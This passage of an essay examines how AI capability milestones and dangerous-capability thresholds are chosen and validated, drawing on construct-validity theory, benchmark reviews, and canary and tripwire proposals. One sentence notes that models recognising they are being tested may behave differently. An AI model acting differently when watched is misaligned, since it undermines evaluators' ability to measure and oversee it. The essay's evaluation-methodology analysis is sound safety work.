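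In the example above, with no shortcut known, the probability should rise from 0.10 to 0.67. A typical fox would stop at about 0.43 and a typical hedgehog at about 0.21. The hedgehog's figure is close to the 0.14 that a real discovery about search would justify, even though the hedgehog has discovered nothing. So we can learn very little about how someone reached a low opinion of a milestone from the opinion itself.

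In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled how experts had explained away their failure to foresee Gorbachev's reforms. Conservatives had expected the Soviet Union to stay as it was, and afterwards they said American pressure had driven it to change. Liberals said its economy was crumbling and it would have changed anyway. Nearly everybody felt they had been close to right, though nobody had been. Either explanation might be true, but neither side had offered its explanation beforehand, when it would have counted as a forecast. "Of course chess was only search" resembles these explanations when it comes from someone who had said nothing about search in advance.

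Still, barely moving isn't always a fault. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, a paper on the psychology of belief, points out that evidence usually contradicts a combination of beliefs and leaves open which one to give up. Take a skeptic who believes (h) that machines lack general intelligence and (a) that a machine without it can't pass a given test. A pass shows that at least one of these is false. If that is all it shows, the probability of h should fall to

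P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h)),

where P(a|h) is how sure the skeptic was about the test, given h. Someone who was 90% sure of h and 50% sure about the test should come down only to 82%. Someone who began at 50% on h, with the same view of the test, should come down to 33%. The confident skeptic looks stubborn and is reasoning correctly.

Only people who already doubted the test can use this defence. If the same skeptic had been 95% sure that no machine without general intelligence could pass, their confidence should have fallen from 90% to 31%. It therefore matters a good deal how firmly people vouch for a milestone before a machine reaches it, but the historical record seldom includes a number for this.

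### Rescuing a theory

Philosophers of science call an assumption added to protect a theory from contrary evidence an ad hoc hypothesis. Scott, in *Moving Too Fast*, proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc when contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it even though it doesn't follow from that evidence combined with the core of their theory and their other assumptions. The claim that a test never required intelligence, made after an AI passes it, is often ad hoc in this sense, because the pass is consistent with the claim but doesn't imply it.

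Ad hoc hypotheses can be right, though. Gershman gives the example of the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who reconciled the odd orbit of Uranus with Newton's theory by positing an unseen planet. Astronomers found the planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by positing another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Le Verrier used the same method both times, so nobody could have told from the form of the hypotheses which one was right.

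In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging the whole series of adjustments instead. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to surprising predictions that come true, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 72 years. He called it degenerating if each revision only accommodates facts already known. His example was Marxism, whose followers had an explanation for every failed prediction, always "cooked up after the event".

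An example from Lakatos's earlier work on geometry fits the AI effect even better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts mathematicians' conjecture that, in every polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals two. A solid shaped like a picture frame breaks the rule. One can save the rule by declaring that solids with holes aren't "normal" polyhedra, but someone who keeps excluding counterexamples this way will eventually be claiming that the rule holds for all the solids for which it holds. Tesler's "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" is that sort of statement. It was more productive to look for a relation that also holds for solids with holes.

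Lakatos warned that his method offers no "instant rationality", as an example from his own circle shows. In 1974 his follower Urbach, with his help, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn showed that younger generations were scoring far higher than their genetically similar parents and grandparents, which heredity could not explain. Someone who judges a downgrade by Lakatos's standard may have to wait years for an answer, which is often too long for a safety decision.

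### Checks that don't take years

One quick but rough test is whether anybody stated the objection before the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces a long dispute over whether evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis came first. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought it did, and others disagree. Even if Whewell was wrong, the date is useful for milestones, because an objection made before the result can't have been chosen to avoid accepting it. Chollet published his in 2019, when language models were still weak. But an early date is not enough. Searle objected in advance to every possible chess computer, and no chess result could prove such a blanket objection wrong.

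It helps to ask what else the objection predicts. "Deep Blue only searches" correctly implied that the program would be useless outside chess and that the same approach would struggle at Go. "It only predicts the next word" makes no testable prediction until the critic names tasks that word prediction can't manage.

A critic who has learned something about a test should be able to name a better one. *Summits and Goalposts* defends Chollet's puzzles, the ARC-AGI series, on these grounds. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. After OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on it in late 2024, Chollet and colleagues released a second version that required more elaborate reasoning about rules. Leading models approached human scores on that version in about a year. In the third version, released in March 2026, the solver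 must explore an interactive environment and work out its goals. Leading models scored below 1% on it at first. Success was defined in advance for each version, which the essay compares to predicting where a planet will be.

That defence is decent but incomplete. As long as people keep designing tests to defeat current machines, there will always be one that current machines fail. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who argue in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, call the habit of always predicting failure just beyond the latest success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, raises the separate concern that the series may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. In ARC-AGI's favour, its underlying definition of intelligence has not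 changed since 2019, and its designers aim for puzzles that people find easy. A replacement that most people would also fail would be much more suspicious.

The last check is whether the critic would make the same objection about a person. Nobody would trust a student's mark if the student had seen the exam paper in advance, so it is fair to object if a machine had access to leaked answers. It is less fair to dismiss a machine's proof because the machine had read a great deal of mathematics, as every mathematician has. Chen and colleagues want comparisons free of bias towards humans, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chollet's argument limits this check. We can infer more from one success by a person than from one by a machine, because we know roughly how people acquire their skills. A critic may therefore apply a double standard, but should explain what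 the machine did differently.

### From "intelligent" to "dangerous"

Safety thresholds concern whether a system can do harm, so its lack of real intelligence is no reason to downgrade them. A program that gets into a hospital's computers by trying millions of routine variations can harm patients even if it has no insight. Chollet wasn't writing about safety, but he grants the principle that performance on a task is the right measure if, and only if, handling that task is all one wants to know about. Deep Blue's reliance on search was a reason to doubt that it could do anything besides play chess, but not a reason to doubt that it could beat Kasparov.

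This answers many objections, because a hospital would need the same defences even if they were entirely right. For example, Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* argues, in reply to Chen and colleagues, that a language model is a dense set of numerical rules for moving words towards plausible neighbours, and that behaving as if one were intelligent is not the same as being intelligent.

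Chollet's condition is strict, however, and tests for dangerous abilities rarely meet it, because testers have to infer from exercises what a model could do to real targets. The ability to do harm is therefore also a construct, and the same arithmetic applies. If we replace "broad ability" with "ability to break into well-defended systems", and 0.6 is the chance of passing by spotting the sort of flaw that exercise writers like to plant, a critic can lower the probability that the model has the ability from 0.67 to 0.14, as with chess.

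If a machine met a milestone through a shortcut that needed no general ability, the result is weaker evidence of intelligence, but it is weaker evidence of danger only if the shortcut would stop working outside the test. Deep Blue's search worked in real games against the best player alive, while the patterns in the Winograd puzzles were no help outside them. Anyone who wants to dismiss a hacking result therefore has to identify a feature of the exercise that real targets lack, as the Winograd patterns were. Testers can then remove that feature and run the exercise again, which makes the dispute much easier to settle than one about the nature of thought.

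The phrase "can do harm" is also open to reinterpretation. It may mean that a model acts alone or that it helps a person, who may be a novice or an expert. The help may have to exceed what a search engine offers. The model may be the laboratory version or the public one, which refuses dangerous requests. If a company settles these points after seeing the results, it could accept every test score and still deny that a model had crossed the threshold. Some of these distinctions are sensible, since a model adds little if a novice can find the same instructions on the web. But the comparison with the web is as easy to abuse as "it's only search" was, and the same checks apply, above all whether anyone chose the comparison beforehand.

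What a sound downgrade permits also depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs an eighth as much as the harm it would reliably prevent, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the dangerous ability is above 12.5%. It isn't worth taking at the original 10%, but it is still worth taking at 14%, the probability that remains if the critic is entirely right about the shortcut. These numbers only illustrate the logic, because nobody has good figures for the costs of real precautions or disasters. But showing that a test is weak isn't enough to show that a company may ignore it.

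Naming a replacement for a downgraded milestone is a good sign in arguments about intelligence, but it is riskier when the milestone is a warning sign. Chollet's group made nobody less safe by replacing one set of puzzles with a harder one. If a company raises a threshold just as a model reaches it, however, the safeguards are delayed until a later model reaches the new threshold.

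## What does the theory of construct validity demand of a threshold?

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and its newest model gets 80 out of 100 questions right on a multiple-choice virology test. The company has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. An employer can check a hiring test by hiring people, waiting a year and seeing whether those with high scores did better. Nobody can check the virology test this way, because that would mean waiting for the disaster the threshold exists to prevent.

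Psychologists had a milder version of this problem in the 1950s. They had tests for traits such as anxiety, but no outcome that settled who was anxious, and a psychiatrist's rating was not obviously better than the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out how to support a test without such an outcome. Most later theorists develop their answer or object to it.

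### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They called this set of laws a nomological network and required that at least some of them involve things people can observe.

In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation is just a fact about two measurements. Once somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become possible, such as that X measures academic ambition. Further predictions can separate the two. If X measures anxiety, students with high scores should also seem tense to their friends, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with social class and career plans. In the example,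 the anxiety predictions come true and the ambition predictions don't, so it is fairly safe to reject the ambition explanation.

A network for "can help a novice" would contain similar predictions. A model with the ability should be able to work out why an experiment failed, and working virologists should judge its advice correct. Novices who use it should get further in harmless laboratory exercises. Cronbach and Meehl wanted "explicit, public steps of inference", so a company that followed them would publish its predictions and say which results would count against its reading of the score. They added that nobody can continue to claim that a test reflects a construct if the results keep coming out negative.

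They also required that the people who use a construct mean roughly the same thing by it. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one and not the other. "Help a novice" is at least as ambiguous. A company may mean someone with no training who follows instructions in a garage, while a government may mean a biology graduate with access to a laboratory. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the threshold has to specify who counts as a novice.

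This approach runs into the problem Gershman described for beliefs in general. Cronbach and Meehl granted that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, so a company that dislikes a result can always blame the test. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. An AI company is unlikely to complete such a network in the weeks before a release.

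### What the form of the test adds to the score

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that a test score reflects both what the test asks about and how it asks. They reanalysed a study from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. Together, the two figures suggest that children who liked a classmate gave that classmate good marks for everything, more than that polite children are honest.

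Two kinds of evidence can expose this: convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement between measures of different things. Psychologists often forgot discriminant evidence. The parts of one test of "social intelligence" correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and up to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think the test measured anything separate from mental alertness.

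Campbell and Fiske would therefore want a company to test at least two subjects by at least two methods. Testers could test twenty models on virology and law, using both multiple-choice and open-ended problems for each subject. If the models' multiple-choice virology scores correlated 0.9 with their multiple-choice law scores but only 0.3 with their open-ended virology scores, the score of 80% would mostly show that the model was good at multiple-choice exams.

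Language models complicate this because larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that a standard technique for extracting a common ability from many correlated scores confuses a model's size with its capability. A high correlation between virology and law scores is therefore weaker evidence against the virology test among models of very different sizes than it would be among students. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative, as would training one model on more biology and checking whether only its virology score rises.

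In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick divided the ways a test can go wrong into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it should cover, as when a virology exam covers textbook facts but omits the practical knowledge people pick up in the lab. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something the test isn't meant to measure affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a chemistry exam is written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail it, or too easy, as when a musician already knows the piece in a sight-reading exam.

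Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest should score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 80% would mean it knows about 73% of the answers. This correction assumes that the wrong options give nothing away, but careless question-writers often make the right answer the longest one. A model can also score lower than its knowledge warrants because it refuses a question that sounds dangerous or puts its answer in the wrong format.

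Messick stressed that what counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill at explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but not to a test of the broader ability to use mathematics and communicate it. Likewise, a talent for patient explanation isn't part of knowing virology, but it matters a great deal when helping a novice. A company that follows Messick has to list what its test leaves out and what else could affect the score, and it can't write either list until it has defined the ability it wants to measure.

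### Does the ability exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think all these theorists are mistaken to try to establish validity by looking at how scores relate to other things. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, and it would be valid even if nobody had ever compared its readings with anything. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score.

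"Can help a novice" does badly by this standard. Whether a model helps depends on the novice, the equipment and what else the novice can look up, so there may be no single quantity in the model that could cause a test score. Knowledge of virology is a better candidate. To check whether it caused the score, testers could hide the questions and show the model only the answer options. If the model still scored 60%, where blind guessing would give 25%, something other than knowledge of virology was contributing a good deal to the original score of 80%.

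A company could avoid the difficulty by defining the threshold as something it can observe directly, such as how often novices complete a particular exercise with the model's help. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a criterion, as opposed to a construct. Such a threshold answers Borsboom and colleagues, but only for the exercise. Because an ethical exercise has to be harmless, a company that wants to know about weapons must still infer from the results how much the model would help someone build one.

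### From 80% to "can help a novice"

The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed a practical way to handle such inferences. The evaluator starts from the intended use of a score and writes out, as an argument, every step from the test responses to the conclusion, then checks the argument for gaps and looks for evidence for each step. A different use requires a different argument, so validating a test for one use doesn't validate it for others. A virology exam might be good enough for choosing a study aid but inadequate for deciding about weapons.

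The company's argument would need at least eight steps:

| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The 80 answers that earned marks are correct | Virologists check the answer key |
| 2. The model would do about as well on similar questions | A planned sample of questions, reworded versions, a margin of error |
| 3. It does well because it knows virology | The same questions without options; new questions that nobody has published |
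| 4. It knows the parts of virology that the dangerous work requires | Experts list the necessary skills, including practical ones, and check that the test covers them |
| 5. It can pass this knowledge on to a novice | Conversations with real novices, which experts grade for accuracy |
| 6. The novice can act on the advice | Laboratory work on a harmless substitute task |
| 7. The novice does better than without the model | A randomly chosen comparison group with books and the web |
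| 8. The result carries over to the dangerous task | Experts compare the two tasks, since nobody can ethically test this directly |

The second step is partly statistical. With 100 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 88%. This assumes the questions are a fair sample of virology. The average can also hide a pattern that matters for the fourth step. Suppose 20 of the questions are about laboratory technique and the rest are factual. A model that missed all 20 and got everything else right would score 80%, and so would one that got all 20 right and missed 20 factual questions. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained to Science News in 2025 that many developers publish only a single accuracy figure per benchmark, which makes it impossible to tell such models apart.

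The seventh step is about uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Measuring uplift requires an experiment with people, and researchers have since run one in a real laboratory. Such experiments have validity problems of their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers may measure only the part of a task that a model makes easier, and that fluent or lengthy text can raise scores by itself. For example, if researchers graded novices' written plans, the novices with a model might get better marks without being any better at laboratory work.

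A long argument can be weak even if every step looks solid. If each of the eight steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument holds with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The score therefore supports the conclusion through this argument much less than any single step suggests. The remaining 57% is not the probability that the model is harmless, because a model could fail the exam and still help a novice in a way the exam didn't test.

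Theorists disagree about whether the argument should go one step further, from "can help a novice" to "the company should add safeguards". Messick counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that supporting what a score means and defending what people do with it are separate tasks that require separate methods. Cizek's separation seems safer for capability thresholds, because someone who thinks a delay would be too expensive should have to say so rather than present it as a doubt about the virology test.

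### How AI benchmarks fare

Most published AI benchmarks come with a much thinner argument. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new tests of language models. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed those, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

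About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, though nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 39% of cases, the developers had chosen at least some questions because they were easy to get, which can skew results in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME, a mathematics contest often used to test models, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

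Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing models. Just over half (53%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third compared their results with those of a similar benchmark, the minimum Campbell and Fiske would have asked for, and slightly fewer compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

These counts are rough, because one person did the main review of most papers. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of them reviewed twice, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits tests that companies release without peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the tests behind safety thresholds. Those tests could be better, since companies spend a lot on them, or worse, since outsiders see less of them.

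Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from political science: everything people might mean by a concept, an explicit definition, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. In their view, AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. In the virology example, the first level is whatever people mean by helping a novice. The second would specify the novice, the kind of help and the observable signs of it. The third is the exam with its answer key, and the fourth is the 80%.

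Skipping the definition also shuts out people who don't know machine learning. Biosecurity specialists and officials can argue about which novice matters without that knowledge, but if the only definition is the test itself, they have to find the assumptions by reading the questions and scoring rules. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting AI researchers to adopt their framework will take a lot of work. They also don't say how much validity is enough, except that the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher.

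*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" for lack of evidence that they are valid. Salaudeen and colleagues are less strict, because they judge a test by the claim it is used to support. If a model can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but showing that it reasons as well as a human expert takes far more evidence. The further a claim goes beyond what testers measured, the more evidence it needs, so a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

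Salaudeen and colleagues have the stronger argument. The 80% score is decent evidence that the model would do well on another virology exam, which is useful to know if a model that can't pass such an exam is unlikely to be much help to anyone. They worry most about official use. The European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and they warn that if the benchmarks don't track the risk, the classification may become meaningless and give a false sense of security.

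Reviewers of safety research have started to apply these standards. Under the scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study gets the top mark for construct validity only if the researchers addressed rival explanations, such as memorisation, and the test separates the target from similar behaviours, such as strategic deception from flattery. A new kind of study doesn't have to agree with other measures, provided that the researchers acknowledge the gap. That exemption is reasonable for a research paper, but it would be rather lenient for a company about to release a model.

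### Problems that human examinees don't have

A person sitting an exam is usually trying to pass, but a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, or how hard the testers try to bring out its best performance. The same model might get 80% when testers ask each question once and allow a one-word answer, and 92% when it can reason at length and look things up. The closest parallel in Cronbach and Meehl is the finding that people's scores on personality tests change when the instructions switch from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer". They thought such changes limit how far one can read a score as a stable trait. For a threshold, the relevant figure is the score a determined user could reach, so testers need to report how the score changes as they try harder.

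However, more effort doesn't always make a test more realistic. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which the best results came from answers that the model produced only rarely, so the model could solve the tasks but was unlikely to on any one attempt. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A hacker can run all 20 answers and see whether any of them breaks in, but a novice in a laboratory can't easily tell the good answers from the bad ones. The best of 20 attempts is therefore a fair measure for hacking but probably too generous for advice to novices.

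Test questions also leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith. They give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. Models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. Training data can also affect scores less directly. Wallach and colleagues mention a finding that models' success at mathematics correlates with how often particular numbers appear in their training data, though this frequency should be irrelevant to reasoning.

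Cronbach and Meehl's distinction between two kinds of coaching helps to separate contamination from learning. Following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, they said that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, the test is still valid, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. A model that has read every virology textbook has had the first kind of coaching, while one that has seen the exam has had the second. Testing a model on unpublished questions will show which kind it has had.

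Once saturated, even a clean test can't distinguish a model that barely knows enough to be useful from one that knows far more. The hardest tier of FrontierMath was saturated by September 2026. A test saturates below 100% if its answer key contains errors. Developers then need a harder test, and they can defend the replacement if the definition of the ability stays the same, as with Chollet's puzzles.

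Models that recognise that they are being tested may also behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### Why a low score and a high score need different arguments

A company can use the virology test in two ways, and a test can be good for one and bad for the other. The company can argue from a high score that the model can help a novice, which requires that a model without that ability would rarely score so well. Or it can argue from a low score that the model cannot help a novice, which requires that a model with that ability would rarely score so badly. An argument of the second kind, that a model lacks a dangerous ability, is called a rule-out, and it is usually based on the model failing an easier test.

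Virology exams are probably better for ruling out a model's ability to guide a novice through laboratory work than for confirming it. It's hard to see how a model could guide a novice through work it couldn't answer basic questions about. But plenty of models might pass the exam and still be useless in the laboratory, because any of the later steps in the table could fail.

Messick's two kinds of irrelevant influence affect the two arguments differently. Anything that makes the test too easy, such as leaked questions, mainly undermines the argument from a high score. Anything that makes it too hard, such as poor elicitation, mainly undermines the rule-out. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that the model can help a novice, and count 80% or more as a high score. All the probabilities below are invented:

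| Conditions of the test | Chance of a high score with the ability | Chance of a high score without it | Probability of the ability after a high score | Probability of the ability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions, full effort | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Unseen questions, weak elicitation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Leaked questions, full effort | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

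Under good conditions, a high score raises the probability only from 20% to 32%, while a low score cuts it to about 2%. Weak elicitation hardly changes what a high score means, but it leaves five times as much doubt after a low one. Leaked questions make a high score nearly worthless but don't weaken the rule-out, since a model that fails even with the answers in its training data probably lacks skill in virology. These results depend on the numbers assumed, and a leak could weaken the rule-out if the model memorised a faulty answer key. But an objection to one of the arguments often doesn't apply to the other. For example, contamination is a good objection to "the model scored 80%, so it is dangerous" but not to "the model scored 30%, so it is safe".

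Wallach and colleagues' advice to demand more evidence when the stakes are higher therefore needs to specify which conclusion requires the extra evidence. If a company wrongly concludes that a model lacks the ability, it releases a dangerous model without the safeguards. If it wrongly concludes that the model has the ability, it adds safeguards it didn't need. The first mistake is usually worse. It is also more tempting, because testers who get a convenient low score have little reason to keep trying for a higher one. A conclusion that the model lacks the ability should therefore face tougher scrutiny, especially of how testers tried to elicit it.

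If companies demand very strong evidence before they rule out a dangerous capability, they may be unable to rule it out merely because their tests are poor. "We can't rule it out" will then cover models with a 5% chance of being dangerous as well as those with a 90% chance. Failing to rule out a capability is different from showing that a model has it, as OpenAI's two announcements about Astra illustrate. To say in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, OpenAI needed only to find that the argument for safety had failed. To declare in September that Astra met the threshold, it needed positive evidence that the model had the ability.

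## How have people proposed to choose the warning signs?

Even a valid test is of little use if it measures the wrong ability. Chess and the Winograd schemas were sensible guesses about what would matter, but they misled experts. Since 2020, researchers have proposed more systematic ways to choose. Some proposals are based on abilities that come years before any danger, and others on the point at which a model could do serious harm.

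### Canaries

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), by Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, uses the term "canaries" for AI milestones that many later milestones depend on. The name comes from the birds coal miners used as an early warning of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when human-level AI will arrive, because the answers vary enormously and don't indicate what to watch for in the meantime.

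One method starts with an event that people want warning of. Researchers first interview experts about what they know first-hand. For example, they ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then meet in mixed groups and draw a map, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A makes progress on B more likely. The milestones with markedly more outgoing arrows than the rest are the canaries, or warning signs.

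Cremer and Whittlestone did a trial run on the arrival of AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 from machine learning or computer science and the rest from psychology, philosophy, neuroscience, mathematics, engineering and the study of animal minds. They began by asking, among other things, what deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would never be able to do. They drew 34 milestones from the answers, including grammar, common sense, causal reasoning and conscious perception.

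At this point they departed from their own method and drew the map themselves, without the experts. Two canaries stood out:

- **Symbol-like representations** are a system's ability to break down what it takes in into separate, abstract parts that it can label and recombine. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depend on this.
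- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge, find it again and revise it. The part of the map that they explain has five arrows leading out of it, to reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, learning continually, coping with delayed rewards, and reasoning by analogy.

The arrow count depends a good deal on how one divides the list of milestones. "Learning from dynamic data" and "continual learning" have almost the same definition, and merging them would leave flexible memory with one fewer arrow. The other canary combines three of the experts' milestones, which probably gave it more arrows than any of the three would have had alone. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's wording, and they acknowledge that several milestones may therefore describe the same problem. They call their map preliminary and one of many possible maps.

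A longer article, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), also counts bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is the only route to an important later milestone. The article adds a third candidate, the ability to reason about things that can't be seen directly, such as someone's intentions.

AI has since reached several of the 34 milestones. The clearest case after the theorems of 2026 is mathematical reasoning, which the list defines partly as developing proofs. AI has also clearly reached grammar and reading comprehension. It is much harder to tell whether the canaries came first, because Cremer and Whittlestone didn't specify a test for them. One could infer that models must have symbol-like representations because they can do mathematics, but that assumes the map is right.

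The evidence about memory is slightly better. Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 still lacking in long-term memory in 2025, after OpenAI's o3 had already done well on Chollet's original puzzles, which look a lot like tests of analogy. That counts a little against the arrow from memory to analogy but doesn't refute it, because an arrow only means "more likely" and flexible memory may not require permanent storage.

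Cremer and Whittlestone also sketched how the method might warn of election manipulation. They supposed that people who run online influence campaigns would name clumsy conversation as the main bottleneck, because targets leave when they notice they are talking to a bot. That bottleneck had largely disappeared by the time GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test. Anyone watching for convincing conversation would have had a clear signal, but they couldn't have inferred from it how many votes such a bot could change.

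Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge the method's weaknesses. A large and varied group should draw a better map but will find it harder to agree on one. Publishing the map could also speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on. Above all, the method assumes a delay between the canary and the developments that follow it. This is probably its weakest point for language models, because their abilities tend to improve together. A canary and the abilities that depend on it could arrive in the same release. Cremer and Whittlestone say that learning how accurate the method is would require using it and tracking its predictions.

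### Tripwires

Holden Karnofsky started from the harm instead. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he used "tripwire" for an ability that would trigger the "then" half of an if-then commitment. AI companies had already published lists of such abilities, but with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky proposed five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability would endanger society if its developer released it widely without special safeguards.
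- Keeping the risk low could require safeguards that are hard to build. If a quick fix would do, the company should simply apply it.
- Without the safeguards, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might appear fairly soon.

The damage has to remain high even after people respond to early incidents. Fraud may fail on this count, because the first wave of AI-assisted fraud would push banks to improve their detection. Six abilities made the list:

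| Ability | Feared harm | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Far more people could cause a catastrophe | Novices try harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Raising a modestly funded state weapons programme to the level of top experts | More countries develop such weapons in secret | People with some expertise try safe tasks that normally need top experts |
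| Raising a modestly funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Attacks on power and water plants, theft of secrets | Hacking experts use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable unknown software flaws | Defenders can't repair flaws fast enough | Specialists see whether the model raises their rate of discovery |
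| Making professional persuasion far cheaper per person persuaded | Manipulated elections | Volunteers see either AI-led or conventional persuasion, at random |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | New dangers arrive faster than safeguards | The model attempts AI researchers' real tasks |

Karnofsky calls the tests in the last column "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no harder practical test would be left to show that, so he thinks a company should then assume a strong possibility of danger. Limit evals also help teams design cheaper tests for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a team can choose questions that a model would have to answer correctly to pass the laboratory exercise.

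He also defined "novice" more precisely than most company policies do. His earlier primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model would reach the tripwire if it gave that person, for instance, more than a 10% chance of success. Specific figures like these are harder to reinterpret after seeing a result, even if people dispute them.

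How Karnofsky made the list is harder to check. He talked to company teams, staff at the American and British AI safety institutes, and subject specialists, then made rough damage estimates with collaborators. He didn't publish the estimates in any depth and called the result a sketch. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That matters because where a tripwire is set determines when such companies have to spend money or stop.

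Karnofsky's list has held up fairly well as a forecast. Twenty-one months after he published it, OpenAI declared that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for hacking, which closely resembles two of his tripwires. Companies have also had to decide whether their models had reached thresholds for biological weapons and AI research. But he deserves only modest credit for foresight, because all six abilities fall into areas that companies were already watching. He also thought the case for very high damage was weaker for hacking than for some of the other abilities, and a dangerous ability can arrive when expected while it remains unclear how much damage it could do.

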